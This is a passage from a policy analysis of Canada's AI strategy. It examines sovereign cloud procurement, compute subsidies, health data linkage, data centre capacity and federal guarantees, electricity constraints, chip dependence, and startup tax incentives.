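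For other sensitive work, it plans to rent a sovereign cloud. Shared Services Canada, which runs the government's computer systems, set strict conditions before the strategy came out, in Shared Services Canada's *REQUEST FOR INFORMATION*. Data must never leave Canada, and neither the provider nor its parent company may be subject to foreign laws that could force access to the data or interrupt the service without Canada's consent. Only small and medium-sized businesses can bid. The department expected to open the competition by September 2026, but there was no public sign of a contract by early December. (It may also award some contracts without advertising them, for security reasons.)

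These conditions create what Geist (2025) calls a "catch-22". A small Canadian company may have no American business for a US court to reach, but it also lacks the resources to match Amazon. One answer is for companies to combine forces. BetaKit's *Canadian cloud providers unite to launch sovereign cloud offering for government* describes a joint offer from four Canadian companies.

The federal government still buys cloud services from American companies, and the sovereign cloud will complement its other cloud contracts, not replace them. In a separate competition, Shared Services Canada invited only Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle to make final bids. According to CFJC Today, the federal government has spent almost $1.3 billion on Amazon, Microsoft and Google cloud services since 2021, including some for "mission-critical" defence applications. *National Defence Has Doubled New Contracts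 With U.S. Tech Giants* (Cosh, 2026) reports that the department has signed new contracts worth $67.7 million with the same three companies.

#### The November definition

In late November 2026, ISED defined a "sovereign" provider for the Compute Access Fund, which helps smaller firms pay for computing power. The provider must be incorporated in Canada, have Canadian owners and decision-makers, run its machines in Canada, and process and store data there. The fund will cover up to 80 per cent of a firm's eligible costs with a sovereign provider, but only up to 50 per cent with the Canadian subsidiary of a foreign company. Both kinds of provider previously qualified for 67 per cent (McIntyre, 2026, *Ottawa just gave its clearest definition yet of sovereign AI*).

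The new rates give startups a strong incentive to choose Canadian-owned providers. On a $100,000 bill, a startup would pay $20,000 with a Canadian-owned provider and $50,000 with Amazon's Canadian subsidiary. The Canadian-owned provider could charge two and a half times as much as Amazon and the startup would pay the same, with taxpayers covering the difference.

However, the fund's definition is weaker than the one for the government's own cloud. A Canadian-owned company with an office in Chicago could qualify for the 80 per cent rate but might well fail Shared Services Canada's test, because a US court could give it orders. *The Three Branches of Digital Sovereignty* (Geist, 2026) makes this objection and quotes the Treasury Board's warning that a Canadian supplier "does not guarantee data will be outside the jurisdiction of foreign courts". The gap matters right away because the fund's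 first call is for health and life sciences (Potter, 2026, *Ottawa's AI compute fund now favours Canadian-owned clouds*). ISED could narrow the gap by requiring firms that handle patient data to hold their own encryption keys.

#### What is left for the hyperscalers?

ISED expects hyperscalers, the few very large cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, to supply much of the AI computing that Canadian business needs by 2030. It welcomes their investment where it clearly benefits Canadians. The companies are also adapting. *Microsoft beefs up its digital sovereignty tech as businesses seek more control* (McIntyre, 2026) reports that Microsoft will let Canadian customers run more of its cloud and AI services on their own machines. Those customers will control the hardware but still depend on Microsoft's software.

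### Why does the data plan start with health?

ISED calls data a "strategic national asset", meaning something Canada should look after and use. Governments hold decades of records that could help train AI systems, but they are in separate databases that researchers and companies can rarely use together. Health data comes first because public health insurance covers nearly everyone, and so nearly everyone has records.

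There are three commitments:

- $100 million for a Health Sector Data Space, which will link datasets for clinical trials, research and measuring how well the system performs. ISED's partner is the Canadian Institute for Health Information, a non-profit organisation that collects national health statistics.
- $100 million to expand VITAL, a platform that connects clinical data from hospitals, to five more provinces. Hospitals in several provinces already run AI applications for tasks such as detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.
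- $200 million for the health mission, which is meant to put AI to work on problems such as emergency-room waits, access to family doctors and physicians' paperwork.

ISED writes that missions should have "clear, measurable targets", but sets none for this one. A measurable target would be something like a 20 per cent cut in the median emergency-room wait by 2030, and the provinces would have to agree to it.

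Hundreds of emergency doctors in Alberta use Jenkins, a tool that writes up their notes, and ISED reports that they see "up to 20 percent more patients per shift". "Up to" usually describes the best result, so the average gain is probably smaller.

#### How good is the evidence from CHARTWatch?

ISED's main example of AI saving lives is CHARTWatch, at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto. It tracks measurements such as blood pressure and heart rate and warns staff hours before a patient is likely to get much worse. ISED reports that unexpected deaths on the ward fell by 26 per cent after the hospital began using it.

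The figure comes from a study by Verma and colleagues (2024) in the Canadian Medical Association Journal. They compared patients admitted to the general medicine ward between November 2020 and June 2022, when staff received the alerts, with patients from the three and a half years before June 2020. The study covered 13,649 admissions to that ward. Deaths among patients not in palliative care fell from 2.1 to 1.6 per cent of admissions, or one fewer death per 200 admissions. After adjustment for differences between the two groups, the risk of death was 26 per cent lower, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 45 per cent lower to no change.

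Verma and colleagues also checked the heart, lung and kidney units, which did not use the system, and found that deaths fell a little there too. Compared with those units, the reduction in deaths on the CHARTWatch ward was 21 per cent, with an uncertainty interval from 50 per cent lower to 24 per cent higher, so chance could explain the whole difference.

The study also took place at only one hospital, without random assignment, and its later period fell during the pandemic. The hospital introduced new procedures for responding to alerts as well, so the software can't be credited with the whole drop in deaths. CHARTWatch probably helps, but the 26 per cent figure is too uncertain to plan around. VITAL could provide a much better test if several of its hospitals introduced the system in random order and compared their death rates.

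### Who decides how the records are used?

Linking health records makes them more useful, but also makes it easier to identify the people in them. Removing names doesn't always prevent this. If only one 43-year-old woman in a small town had a heart transplant last March, her neighbours could recognize her record. Each additional linked dataset adds more clues.

Commercial use is a separate concern. ISED counts more than 80 Canadian companies working with health data and AI, and wants the data to create business opportunities. A patient may be happy for a university to use her scan to study heart disease, but not for a company to use it to build a product.

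ISED says the data will be "secure, private and standardized". One good way to do this is to have researchers analyse records inside a locked-down system and take away only the totals. Provincial health privacy laws also apply. Ontario's lets researchers use identifiable records without each patient's consent, but only if a research ethics board has approved the plan. These safeguards could work well, but the strategy doesn't specify which companies will get access, whether patients can opt out, or whose cloud will hold the data. If an American company's cloud holds it, the whole country will have the same problem as the Toronto hospital.

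Many First Nations apply their own principles, known as OCAP (ownership, control, access and possession), to data about their people. These cover harms to a community as well as to individuals. A study reporting high addiction rates on a named reserve could hurt everyone who lives there, even if it identified no one. First Nations object that others hold the data and make the decisions, and the Canadian government has a similar complaint about the United States.

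ISED promises to help Indigenous peoples decide for themselves how their communities build and use AI, and to help develop shared standards for training AI on Indigenous data. But it doesn't say how much funding it will provide, and its descriptions of VITAL and the Health Sector Data Space include no role for Indigenous governments. A smaller project comes closer to giving Indigenous people control. Digital Journal's *$10M backs northern research facility and Indigenous data platform* (2026) reports that in June a Canada Foundation for Innovation program funded a data platform that Indigenous people are building themselves.

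### What would an alliance with Germany add?

Canada and Germany launched the Sovereign Technology Alliance in February 2026. The two countries plan to use common AI models, share digital infrastructure and research, and agree on standards for testing AI systems. ISED wants more countries to join and hopes members will open government contracts to one another's companies.

A Canadian cloud company that could sell to both governments would have a larger market and a better chance of covering its costs. But Canada would share control, because Canadian data on a server in Frankfurt would come under German law. The OVHcloud case shows that the laws of friendly countries can conflict.

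A closer link with the European Union would come with more explicit conditions. According to Geist (2026), in *What If the U.S. Demanded This?*, a leaked draft statement for October's Canada–EU summit showed that the two sides planned to give Canada "associated country status" under the EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act. This would let Canadian companies compete for some sensitive European government work. In return, Canada would have to keep its cloud market open to European companies and give them equivalent access to public contracts. That would be hard to reconcile with a sovereign cloud competition open only to small and medium-sized businesses. Geist argues that Canada would be swapping one source of outside pressure for another. Still, depending partly on Europe and partly on the United States is safer than depending almost entirely on either.

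### Is partial control worth having?

Some advocates of sovereignty think partial measures achieve nothing. In *Canada’s National Security Framework Will Live or Die* (2026), Matthew da Mota of the Canadian Shield Institute, a think tank, writes that autonomy built on digital systems Canada doesn't own or control "isn't autonomy at all". Taken literally, this sets a standard Canada can't meet soon, because even a Canadian-owned cloud needs foreign chips and software.

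ITIF argues that a Canadian copy of Amazon's cloud would cost more, do less and be easier to hack, because the largest companies spend far more on security. Hackers linked to China got into at least 20 federal networks over four years, and Canadian ownership would not have stopped them from using stolen passwords. ITIF would limit the strictest rules to defence, intelligence and classified systems. For other systems, it wants customers to hold their own encryption keys, contracts that make it easy to change providers, and a law limiting compliance with foreign orders that conflict with Canadian law.

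British Columbia's experience supports the argument about cost. According to Osler, the province had strict rules on where public bodies could store personal information, but loosened them in 2021 so that those bodies could use modern tools.

ITIF's argument is less convincing on the risk of being cut off. Better security keeps out hackers, but it doesn't prevent the US government from lawfully ordering a provider to stop serving a customer. The lack of known CLOUD Act cases doesn't show that this risk is low, since those cases concern access to data. ITIF compares the cloud to GPS, the American satellite navigation system, which Canada uses without owning. But the European Union built its own system, Galileo, partly to avoid relying on GPS. Canada could hardly afford to do the same alone, which is a good argument for the alliance with Germany.

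Partial control is worth having when it addresses a specific risk. The Toronto hospital could keep its own encryption keys, store an up-to-date copy of its records with a Canadian provider, and practise switching to that copy once a year. If the US government cut the hospital off from its American supplier, it might lose some of its best software for a while, but its doctors could still look up patient records such as allergies.

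## How much computing power will be built, and who will pay?

Companies in talks with Ottawa have proposed 850 MW of sovereign computing power by 2030, about 15 per cent of what ISED expects Canadian business to need. Private investors would pay for most of it. The federal government plans to pay for a public supercomputer, help smaller AI companies rent computing power, and guarantee contracts so that Canadian companies can get 500 MW. The guarantees could cost taxpayers almost nothing or several billion dollars, depending on their terms and on whether demand for AI holds up.

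### The $2 billion that came first

In December 2024, the government explained how it would divide the $2 billion that year's budget set aside for compute. The Government of Canada (2025) gives the original size of the Compute Access Fund, and BetaKit's *Canadian government opens $300-million AI Compute Access Fund in latest AI commitment* gives the amount for the supercomputer program. Ryan's *Accelerate Your AI Innovation with Canada's New AI Compute Access Fund*, a consulting firm's guide, gives the figure for existing public systems.

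| Part of the 2024 plan | $ million |
|---|---:|
| AI Sovereign Compute Infrastructure Program (the supercomputer) | 705 |
| Compute Access Fund | 300 |
| Upgrades to existing public computing systems | 200 |
| The rest, including the AI Compute Challenge for commercial data centres | about 795 |

A year later, Budget 2025 promised $925.6 million over five years for "sovereign public AI infrastructure". But $800 million of that came from the previous budget, according to Unpublished's *Carney's budget reveals $925.6 million plan to support 'sovereign public AI infrastructure'* (2025). About $126 million was new, which probably explains why ISED now writes of "more than $2 billion" in existing investments. With the strategy's extra $700 million for the Access Fund, the total is about $2.8 billion.

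The $2.8 billion is a lot for a research program but not for building data centres. Bell, the telecom company, plans a 1.2 GW site in Saskatchewan as part of a $50 billion buildout. If the $50 billion covers the whole site, including chips, each megawatt would cost about $42 million. At that price, $2.8 billion would build less than 70 MW, and $1 billion of it is for renting compute rather than building.

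Justin Trudeau's government had a much bigger plan. In December 2024, it offered $15 billion in loans and equity for data centres backed by Canadian pension funds, hoping to generate $45 billion in projects. The Logic reported that the program never launched and that Carney's first budget did not revive it.

### How big will the public supercomputer be?

ISED promises a "world-leading" public supercomputer by 2031 for researchers and SMEs, but its promise doesn't include a site, an operator or a size.

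The competition to build the AI supercomputing infrastructure began before the strategy came out. Organisations sent in statements of interest in 2025, and the Government of Canada's *Canada launches national initiative to build large-scale AI supercomputing capacity* (2026) opened the call for full applications on 15 April. The call closed on 1 June, three days before Carney launched the strategy, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada closes call for applications*. HCAMag's *Applications open for Ottawa’s AI supercomputing program* reports that successful applicants will design, build, operate and maintain the infrastructure, which must be Canadian-owned.

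The call covers only ISED's "Infrastructure Build Layer", meaning the data centre, the hardware and the people who keep the systems running. A separate "National Service Layer" will presumably cover who gets time on the machine and who helps them use it, which could matter more to a ten-person company than the machine's size.

Applicants propose the design, so the site and size will probably depend on who wins, but the budget gives a rough idea of the size. At Bell's price per megawatt, $705 million would pay for about 17 MW, enough for roughly 10,000 advanced AI chips. The full $925.6 million would pay for only 22 MW. If the money also has to cover electricity and staff, the machine will be smaller.

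This could still be a very good research computer. El Capitan, the American government's scientific supercomputer that ranked first in the world in 2025, draws about 30 MW. But a machine that would have ranked near the top in 2025 may not be world-leading in 2031, and it would draw only about 2 per cent as much power as the largest commercial AI data centre.

### Who gets help from the Compute Access Fund?

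On 25 November 2026, ISED's *Government of Canada to make announcement on AI compute* (2026) told reporters to expect news from Solomon in Toronto the next day. He announced the fund's next phase, with new subsidy rates, a call for health and life sciences projects, and 45 more recipients. BetaKit's *Feds will now pay 80 percent of costs* (2026) gives the conditions. An applicant must:

- be incorporated in Canada and have fewer than 500 employees;
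- have revenue, or have raised a Series A round (usually a startup's first large sale of shares to venture capital investors);
- be developing an AI product or service, with a plan to sell it;
- have compute costs between $100,000 and $5 million;
- already have an agreement with a compute provider.

A bakery that wants to use AI to plan its orders therefore doesn't qualify, and neither do two founders with a prototype but no revenue or Series A funding. Health companies have until 4 January 2027 to submit full applications, according to Telecompaper's *Canadian govt boosts investment in AI Compute Access Fund*.

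The new rates favour Canadian-owned providers, at 80 per cent compared with 50 per cent for subsidiaries of foreign companies. In the first round, the rates depended on location instead of ownership. ISED's *Program Guide* set them at two-thirds of the cost for Canadian cloud services and half for services from outside Canada.

The higher rate sends more business to Canadian providers, but it means the fund can support less computing. The fund has committed a little over $118 million to 89 companies, which leaves about $880 million. That would support $1.1 billion worth of computing at 80 per cent, compared with $1.3 billion at the old rate of two-thirds.

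If awards keep averaging $1.3 million, the remaining money will reach about 660 more companies. With the 89 funded so far, that would be roughly a fifth of the 3,500 Canadian firms that ISED counts as developing AI. This is much broader coverage than the strategy's loans and grants provide for businesses that only want to use AI.

Delay has been a bigger problem for the fund than a lack of money. Applications for the first round closed in July 2025. The first 44 companies heard in May 2026 that they would get funding and the next 45 in November, so some waited 16 months. In that time, a young AI company can easily run out of cash or change its product. By the end of November, the fund had committed less than 40 per cent of its original $300 million.

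The fund also doesn't help companies that can't find a provider willing to sell to them, because applicants need an agreement with a provider before they apply. If capacity is scarce, subsidies may partly push up the price of existing capacity. Solomon responds that subsidised customers create demand, which persuades investors to build. That is plausible over several years, but it doesn't help a startup that needs chips now.

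### How close would new data centres come to 5.5 GW?

ISED expects private companies to build the large data centres. From 15 January to 15 February 2026, it invited Canadian firms and consortia to propose sites of more than 100 MW that would serve a broad range of Canadian clients. ISED's *Enabling large-scale sovereign AI data centres* lists the selection criteria, including economic benefit, Indigenous participation, energy use, readiness and cost. Torys (2026) adds that the sovereignty criteria covered ownership, control, where the data is kept and the use of Canadian vendors. The government would then sign memoranda of understanding with the best candidates. Such memoranda usually state intentions without obliging anyone to build.

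By June, ISED said that partnerships were "being finalized" and had proposed 850 MW by 2030, with room to grow to 2.3 GW. It put the investment in the "tens of billions". At Bell's price per megawatt, 850 MW would cost about $35 billion and 2.3 GW about $96 billion, so ISED's description is about right. All the federal compute money would cover about 8 per cent of the $35 billion. The rest would have to come from lenders and investors, who would expect to be repaid from customer revenue.

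The table compares these proposals with the need ISED cites. BetaKit's *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government’s 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge* (2026) gives the size of Bell's site and cites a Boston Consulting Group report for the 300 MW. The research group Epoch AI published the estimate for Colossus 2, an American site, in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*.

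| | MW | Share of 5.5 GW (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| AI data centre capacity in Canada now | 300 | 5 |
| Budget 2026's promise of access for Canadian AI companies | 500 | 9 |
| Proposed partnerships, by 2030 | 850 | 15 |
| Colossus 2, the largest operating AI data centre (September 2026) | 946 | 17 |
| Bell's planned site in Saskatchewan | 1,200 | 22 |
| Proposed partnerships at full size, no date given | 2,300 | 42 |
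| Canadian commercial need by 2030, as cited by ISED | 5,500 | 100 |

Adding these rows together could count some capacity twice. ISED's summary of the partnerships names no companies, so Bell's site may be one of them. If it is, only part of the site can be due by 2030, because the whole site is bigger than 850 MW. The 500 MW could also be space in the same buildings. The figures may not be comparable either, since Epoch AI counts only the power that reaches the computers, while developers often include cooling.

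The 5.5 GW estimate is the least certain number. ISED writes that "estimates vary" and doesn't name the analysis it used. The partnerships would supply 28 per cent of what Canadian companies need by 2030 if that need is 3 GW, but only 11 per cent if it is 8 GW. Going from 300 MW to 5.5 GW in about four years would require doubling capacity roughly once a year. A single American site already has three times as much power as all of Canada's AI data centres, so building at this speed is possible, but Canada has never done it.

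Under any of these assumptions, most of the capacity would be foreign-owned, as ISED accepts. Meta is planning a site in Alberta that BetaKit has called the largest in Canada, though it has said the same of Bell's project. The sovereign share is therefore better seen as an alternative for customers who need one, such as hospitals and defence contractors, than as Canada's main supply.

### How would Ottawa's guarantee for 500 MW work?

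In Budget 2026, the government promises to help Canadian AI companies get access to 500 MW of sovereign compute "through new financial tools, such as backstops and offtake agreements", according to the wording BetaKit quotes. The quoted wording includes no deadline or cost, and the details appear to be still under development. The promise drew less attention than the budget's tax incentive for investors.

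#### Why a startup can't get capacity

Suppose a developer wants to borrow $4 billion to build a 100 MW data centre. Before lending, the bank wants contracts that cover most of the capacity for many years. A large American AI company can sign for all 100 MW immediately, and the bank will trust it to pay. Twenty Canadian startups could together use the same 100 MW, but each has enough cash for perhaps 18 months. The bank would give their contracts very little weight, so the developer sells the capacity to the American company.

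Sean Mullin, a former economic adviser to the prime minister who helped design the $2 billion compute plan, described this to BetaKit as a "chicken-and-egg" problem, because the startups need compute to grow but can't get it until they have grown. Ali Asaria of Transformer Lab said, "Almost nobody has capacity available at any price."

#### What a guarantee changes

Ottawa seems likely to gather startups into pools and guarantee their offtake agreements, which are contracts signed before a plant exists to buy its future output, in this case computing power. Under this backstop, the government would cover the shortfall if the startups couldn't pay, so the bank could rely on the government's credit instead of theirs. Ottawa has used similar tools to get carbon capture and mining projects started.

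According to BetaKit, developers can already choose among buyers. If so, many of these data centres would be built without federal help, and the guarantee would add less than 500 MW to Canada's total. It would mainly affect who gets to use the data centres. That may well be worth doing, since a data centre in Saskatchewan that serves only American companies does little for Canadian startups.

#### What taxpayers could lose

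Suppose a pool of startups agrees to pay $100 million a year for compute, with a full federal backstop. Startups responsible for $40 million of that then go bankrupt. If demand for AI is still strong, the data centre's operator rents their share to someone else at the same price and the government pays nothing. If prices have fallen by half, the government owes $20 million a year. If nobody wants the capacity, the government owes the full $40 million a year.

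The bankruptcies and the fall in prices would probably happen at the same time. A slump in AI would bankrupt many startups at once and leave nobody to take over their contracts. A guarantee like this can appear to cost nothing for years and then become very expensive.

At Bell's price, 500 MW would cost about $21 billion to build. In the worst case, the government could lose about $5 billion if it guaranteed contracts worth a quarter of that, or about $21 billion if it guaranteed the full amount. Losses that large are unlikely, because almost every customer would have to disappear soon after opening. But AI chips lose value quickly, so selling the equipment wouldn't recover much.

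The government can limit its risk by guaranteeing only part of each contract, charging a fee and setting an end date. It could also reserve the right to use idle capacity. A senior official told The Logic in 2025 that Ottawa might buy compute for government use, and a tax agency or weather service could probably use spare chips. Leaving the developer with some of the risk matters most, because a developer that gets paid either way has no reason to check whether its customers can pay.

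Mullin called 500 MW "a reasonable target" because it is large compared with today's 300 MW but may be a small share of demand by 2028 or 2029. He helped design the earlier plan, so he is not neutral, but his argument is sound if demand grows as expected. If it doesn't, taxpayers will be paying for more capacity than is needed.

### Electricity, water and local consent

ISED calls the electricity grid both an asset and a constraint. More than 83 per cent of Canada's electricity comes from renewable and low-emission sources, and cold weather makes cooling cheaper. But little power is available for large AI projects today. A 100 MW data centre running around the clock uses about as much electricity as 80,000 Canadian homes. At 5.5 GW, data centres would use roughly 8 per cent of the electricity Canada now generates.

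The national average is also a poor guide to the largest projects. Alberta and Saskatchewan, where Meta and Bell plan to build, generate most of their electricity from fossil fuels. Unless the companies supply their own clean power, the sites' emissions will be much higher than ISED's figures suggest.

The government wants to double the country's electricity capacity by 2050, and Budget 2026 proposes $52 billion more for electrification. Reevely (2026) reports in *The Liberals pledge $52B more to double Canada’s electricity capacity by 2050* that extending tax credits accounts for an estimated $38.5 billion of that. Digital Journal's *Canada puts $10B behind landmark $70B electricity build* (2026) reports that the Churchill Falls and Gull Island hydro projects in Labrador would add 14 GW, more than twice the 5.5 GW. But large dams and transmission lines take many years to build, and homes,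 cars and factories will also need the power, so these projects will do little for data centres that need to open by 2030.

#### The September principles

On 3 September 2026, in Markham, Ontario, Solomon announced five principles for new data centres. ISED's *Canada's Responsible Data Centre Development Principles* (2026) sets out what developers must do:

1. Create lasting benefits for the host community and Indigenous rights holders.
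2. Pay for the power lines, substations and generation their projects require, so that households don't.
3. Minimise their use of fresh water and other environmental impacts, and report on both.
4. Give local governments and Indigenous communities clear information early, in a form that others can verify.
5. Bring strategic value to Canada, such as investment, research or access to compute.

Twenty-three companies signed the federal pledge at the start. They include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the AI developers Anthropic, Cohere, Meta and OpenAI, and Canadian data centre operators such as Bell, Telus and ThinkOn (Hemmadi, 2026, *AI giants sign federal pledge that Canadian data centres will bring benefits*). ISED's *Government of Canada welcomes 19 additional signatories* (2026) announced that another 19 joined on 22 September, for a total of 42. The new signatories include Nvidia, IBM,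 Lenovo and Vantage (Telecompaper, *Nvidia, IBM, Lenovo, Vantage sign up to Canadian responsible data centres pact*).

The principles don't bind anyone. BetaKit's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and others sign Canada’s new data centre framework* points out that they have no binding definitions and no penalties. When asked whether Ottawa would hold the signatories to account, Solomon said provincial regulators could write rules with "more legislative teeth". This is partly because provinces regulate electricity and municipalities control land use. Ontario and Alberta have proposed rules meant to make data centres pay the full cost of their power.

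The wording is also open to dispute. A company must pay for grid upgrades "directly attributable" to its project. That clearly covers a substation that serves only the data centre, but it is much less clear whether it covers a new transmission line that also serves a growing town. If the data centre closes after eight years, other customers could have to pay for a line meant to last 40. A province could prevent this by requiring a deposit or a long minimum contract.

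The principles favour closed-loop cooling, which reuses the same water but often needs more electricity than cheaper systems that let water evaporate. A town short of water in a dry summer might sensibly choose a different system from a town with a strained grid, and the principles allow for this by asking developers to take account of local conditions.

Solomon calls the principles a "tool" for local authorities, and they may be useful as one. A town council can ask a signatory for the independently verifiable figures it promised on water, power and noise, and can refuse to rezone the land until the signatory provides them. The principles leave existing provincial, municipal and Indigenous approvals in place, according to w.media's *Canada introduces national rules for data center development*, but they don't give communities any new power to refuse a data centre. Developers must "engage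 early" with Indigenous rights holders, a weaker duty than obtaining their consent.

Local consent for data centres will be hard to win. More than two-thirds of Canadians oppose a data centre near their home, according to an Angus Reid Institute poll cited by BetaKit, and several large projects have already met strong local opposition. Some of this opposition may soften if residents see benefits. Data centres employ many people during construction but few afterwards, so lower property taxes or cheap compute for a local college may persuade residents more than promises of jobs.

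Ottawa could make the principles binding on some companies without a new law by writing them into its guarantees for the 500 MW. A developer that broke its promise on water or power costs would then lose its federal backing.

### The chips would still be foreign

Even a Canadian-owned data centre running on Canadian hydro power would depend on imported chips. ISED acknowledges that factories abroad make nearly all graphics processing units (GPUs), the specialised chips that do most AI work. Chips and servers usually make up more than half the cost of an AI data centre. If that holds for the 850 MW, more than $17 billion of the $35 billion would go to equipment that relies on foreign suppliers, though Canadian firms would do some of the assembly, networking and cooling.

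If the United States stopped selling AI chips to Canada, existing data centres would keep running, whereas Canada could lose an American cloud service overnight. But Canada couldn't expand its data centres or replace chips as they failed or became outdated, and within several years its compute would be far behind. Owning data centres therefore gives Canada more time to respond, but leaves it dependent on American chips.

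The strategy's plans for chips are modest. ISED promises to "further enhance and secure" Canada's chip design and fabrication, building on a plan to spin off the National Research Council's Photonics Fabrication Centre. Photonic chips use light to carry data. Data centres need these chips to connect their computers, but the chips don't replace GPUs.

Tenstorrent, which designs AI chips, appears to be pitching itself to Ottawa as a Canadian alternative to Nvidia, the dominant supplier of GPUs. *Tenstorrent is lobbying Ottawa for data-centre funding and sovereign AI contracts* (McIntyre, 2026) reports that the company's representatives met federal officials five times in six months to seek both. Tenstorrent began in Toronto in 2016 but moved its headquarters to the United States in 2023. It would probably fail the ownership and control test that Ottawa now applies to cloud providers, if Ottawa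 extended that test to chip companies. Like Nvidia, it relies on other companies to manufacture its chips. Buying from it would give Canada a second supplier, which would help if Nvidia's chips were scarce or expensive, but probably not much if Washington restricted exports.

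## How will the government back Canadian AI companies?

The government plans to buy shares in Canadian AI companies, cut taxes for their founders and investors, and buy more of what they make. The tax cut is the most detailed of these plans, but it appears to reward a founder who sells to a foreign buyer as much as one who keeps building in Canada. The largest planned federal investment, up to $1.6 billion, is in one company, Cohere. That is more than three times the size of the fund the strategy creates for the whole industry.

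### Do nearly 70 per cent of startups leave?

ISED wants to prevent losses like Tenstorrent's move from Toronto to the United States. It argues that Canadian research leads the world but that the companies built on it too often grow elsewhere, and that "nearly 70 percent of Canadian-led startups" end up headquartered abroad.

ISED names no source, but the figure almost certainly comes from Leaders Fund, a venture capital firm. The Deep Dive's *Only A Third Of Canadian-Led Startups Stay In Canada* (2025) reports the firm's finding that 32.4 per cent of "high-potential" Canadian-led startups were headquartered in Canada in 2024, which leaves 67.6 per cent abroad. Nearly half were in the United States. The study covered 2,932 companies that had raised at least US$1 million between 2015 and 2024, according to Better Dwelling's *Canadians Leaving To Create Startups Abroad*.

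ISED's wording is too broad. The study leaves out startups that raised little or no money and isn't limited to AI, and its figure of 67.6 per cent based outside Canada appears to describe only companies launched in 2024. Among companies launched from 2015 to 2019, more than 67 per cent were based in Canada.

The count may also include companies that Canadians founded abroad, although "ending up" abroad suggests that they started in Canada. Keeping a Canadian who went to California to study and founded a company there would take a different policy from keeping Tenstorrent. The newest figure may also be too high because a young company is counted only once it has raised US$1 million. Leaders Fund found that Canadian-led startups in the United States raise more than those in Canada, and if they also raise it sooner, they will be overrepresented in the latest group. Even so, a fall from 67 to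 32 per cent is probably too large to be a quirk of the data.

Canadian startups have the most trouble after their first funding round. BDC's *Canada's Venture Capital Landscape 2026* (2026) describes fairly strong investment at the earliest stage, a bottleneck when companies need larger sums, and heavy reliance on foreign money after that.

### What would a government stake buy?

The $500 million Canadian Tech Growth Fund is meant for companies at that later stage. It will provide "flexible growth capital" and will sometimes take an ownership stake.

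Suppose an AI company worth $360 million sells the fund $40 million of new shares. The money goes into the company, which is now worth $400 million, and the government owns a tenth of it. If another firm later buys the company for $1 billion, the government gets $100 million, assuming the company has issued no more shares. If the company fails, the government probably gets nothing.

Owning a tenth of a company wouldn't let the government stop it from moving to California. The government would need a special right, such as a veto over moving the headquarters. Other investors tend to dislike such rights because they leave fewer possible buyers. BetaKit's *Canada’s AI strategy looks to shift government from startup supporter to stakeholder* quotes Ben Bergen, head of the Canadian Venture Capital & Private Equity Association, as saying the government wants "market terms" and "minority positions".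 A fund that invests on those terms can help a company grow but has little power to keep it in Canada.

The $500 million fund is also small. ISED counts $3.1 billion of venture capital invested in Canadian AI in 2025, so the fund equals about two months of that investment. It will make a noticeable difference only if private investors invest alongside it.

When the strategy came out, investors didn't know who would choose the companies. Senia Rapisarda of the investment firm HarbourVest Canada asked whether it would be a government department, BDC or a private manager (McIntyre, 2026, *Tech leaders welcome new AI funding but warn against government overreach*). BDC has the most experience investing in startups, but it might have to set up the fund during a merger, because Budget 2026 would merge it with Export Development Canada, another federal lender (McIntyre, 2026, *Tech CEOs and investors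 get big tax breaks in a Liberal budget*).

Speed may matter as much as judgement. Boris Wertz, a venture capitalist, told The Logic that large AI funding rounds can come together in weeks, and that a slow government fund will be "left with companies that can't raise". He has an interest in leaving the choice of companies to investors like himself, but the Compute Access Fund's long delays support his point about speed.

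The government may use the $25 billion Canada Strong Fund, a sovereign wealth fund, for larger investments. The Deep Dive's *Carney Government's National AI Strategy to Launch Startup Fund* describes the Tech Growth Fund as making smaller investments and the Canada Strong Fund as making larger ones in "national champions".

Part of the $130 million for the three National AI Institutes (about $43 million each if split evenly) will support companies at an earlier stage by paying for "Founders-in-Residence", entrepreneurs who would presumably work with researchers to build companies around their discoveries. In a similar private effort, Mila and the venture firm Inovia Capital launched a US$100 million fund in January 2026 to back more than 55 companies coming out of Canadian universities. The average of less than US$2 million per company is enough to start one, but not to get it through the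 later bottleneck.

### How would the new tax break work?

The strategy vaguely promises to "explore mechanisms" for reinvestment. After its release, more than 100 business leaders backed a campaign for a firmer commitment, as *Investors and CEOs are urging Ottawa to expand tax breaks for entrepreneurs* (McIntyre, 2026) reports. They got much of what they wanted in November, when Budget 2026 proposed a Canada Growth Incentive that would exempt up to $15 million of gains on shares in eligible companies from capital gains tax.

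A founder who makes $15 million from selling her company would keep nearly 96 per cent of it, compared with 71 per cent before, according to BetaKit's *Canada to implement QSBS-style tax incentive and ‘level playing field’ with US* (2026). That is about $14.4 million instead of $10.7 million.

Most startup investors rely on a few successes to cover their losses on many failures. Suppose an Ontario investor in the top tax bracket puts $100,000 into each of ten startups. Nine fail, and she sells her shares in the tenth for $2.1 million. She gains $2 million on the tenth and loses $900,000 on the others, so she is $1.1 million ahead before tax. At present she would pay about 27 per cent of that in tax and keep roughly $800,000, assuming she had already used up the existing lifetime exemption for small-business shares (about $1.25 million). With the incentive she could keep close to the full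 $1.1 million. If all ten startups failed, the incentive would not benefit her.

The model is an American tax rule for "qualified small business stock". Congress raised the US limit from US$10 million, the figure BetaKit gives, to US$15 million for shares issued after 4 July 2025.

| | Canada's proposal | US rule for newer shares |
|---|---|---|
| Largest exempt gain | $15 million | US$15 million, or ten times the investment if that is more |
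| Company's assets when it issues the shares | Up to $100 million | Up to US$75 million |
| Main time condition | Business mainly in Canada for at least two years after the shares are issued | Investor holds the shares for five years, or three for a partial exemption |

The American exemption is still more generous for very large gains, but the Canadian one would remove most of the tax difference for a founder who expects to make, say, $5 million.

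To qualify for the exemption, a startup must be a Canadian-controlled private corporation when it issues the shares. When the investor sells them, the company must still be resident in Canada and be either private or listed on a Canadian stock exchange. A founder who reincorporates in Delaware before selling would lose the exemption. BetaKit lists no conditions on the buyer, so a founder who sells a Canadian company to Google would seem to qualify.

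The second part of the incentive would give investors more time to reinvest. They can already postpone tax on a gain if they put the money into another Canadian small business by the end of the following calendar year. The budget would give them up to five years in some circumstances. The extra time may help more than it seems, because a founder who has just sold a company rarely has another good investment waiting.

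The government expects the two measures to cost $715 million over five years, more than the whole Tech Growth Fund. Private investors would choose the companies, which avoids Wertz's objection, but taxpayers would subsidise some investments that investors would have made anyway. Parliament still has to pass the change.

The incentive does little about another reason companies leave, which ISED itself identifies: they move south to find customers.

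### Can the government be a better customer?

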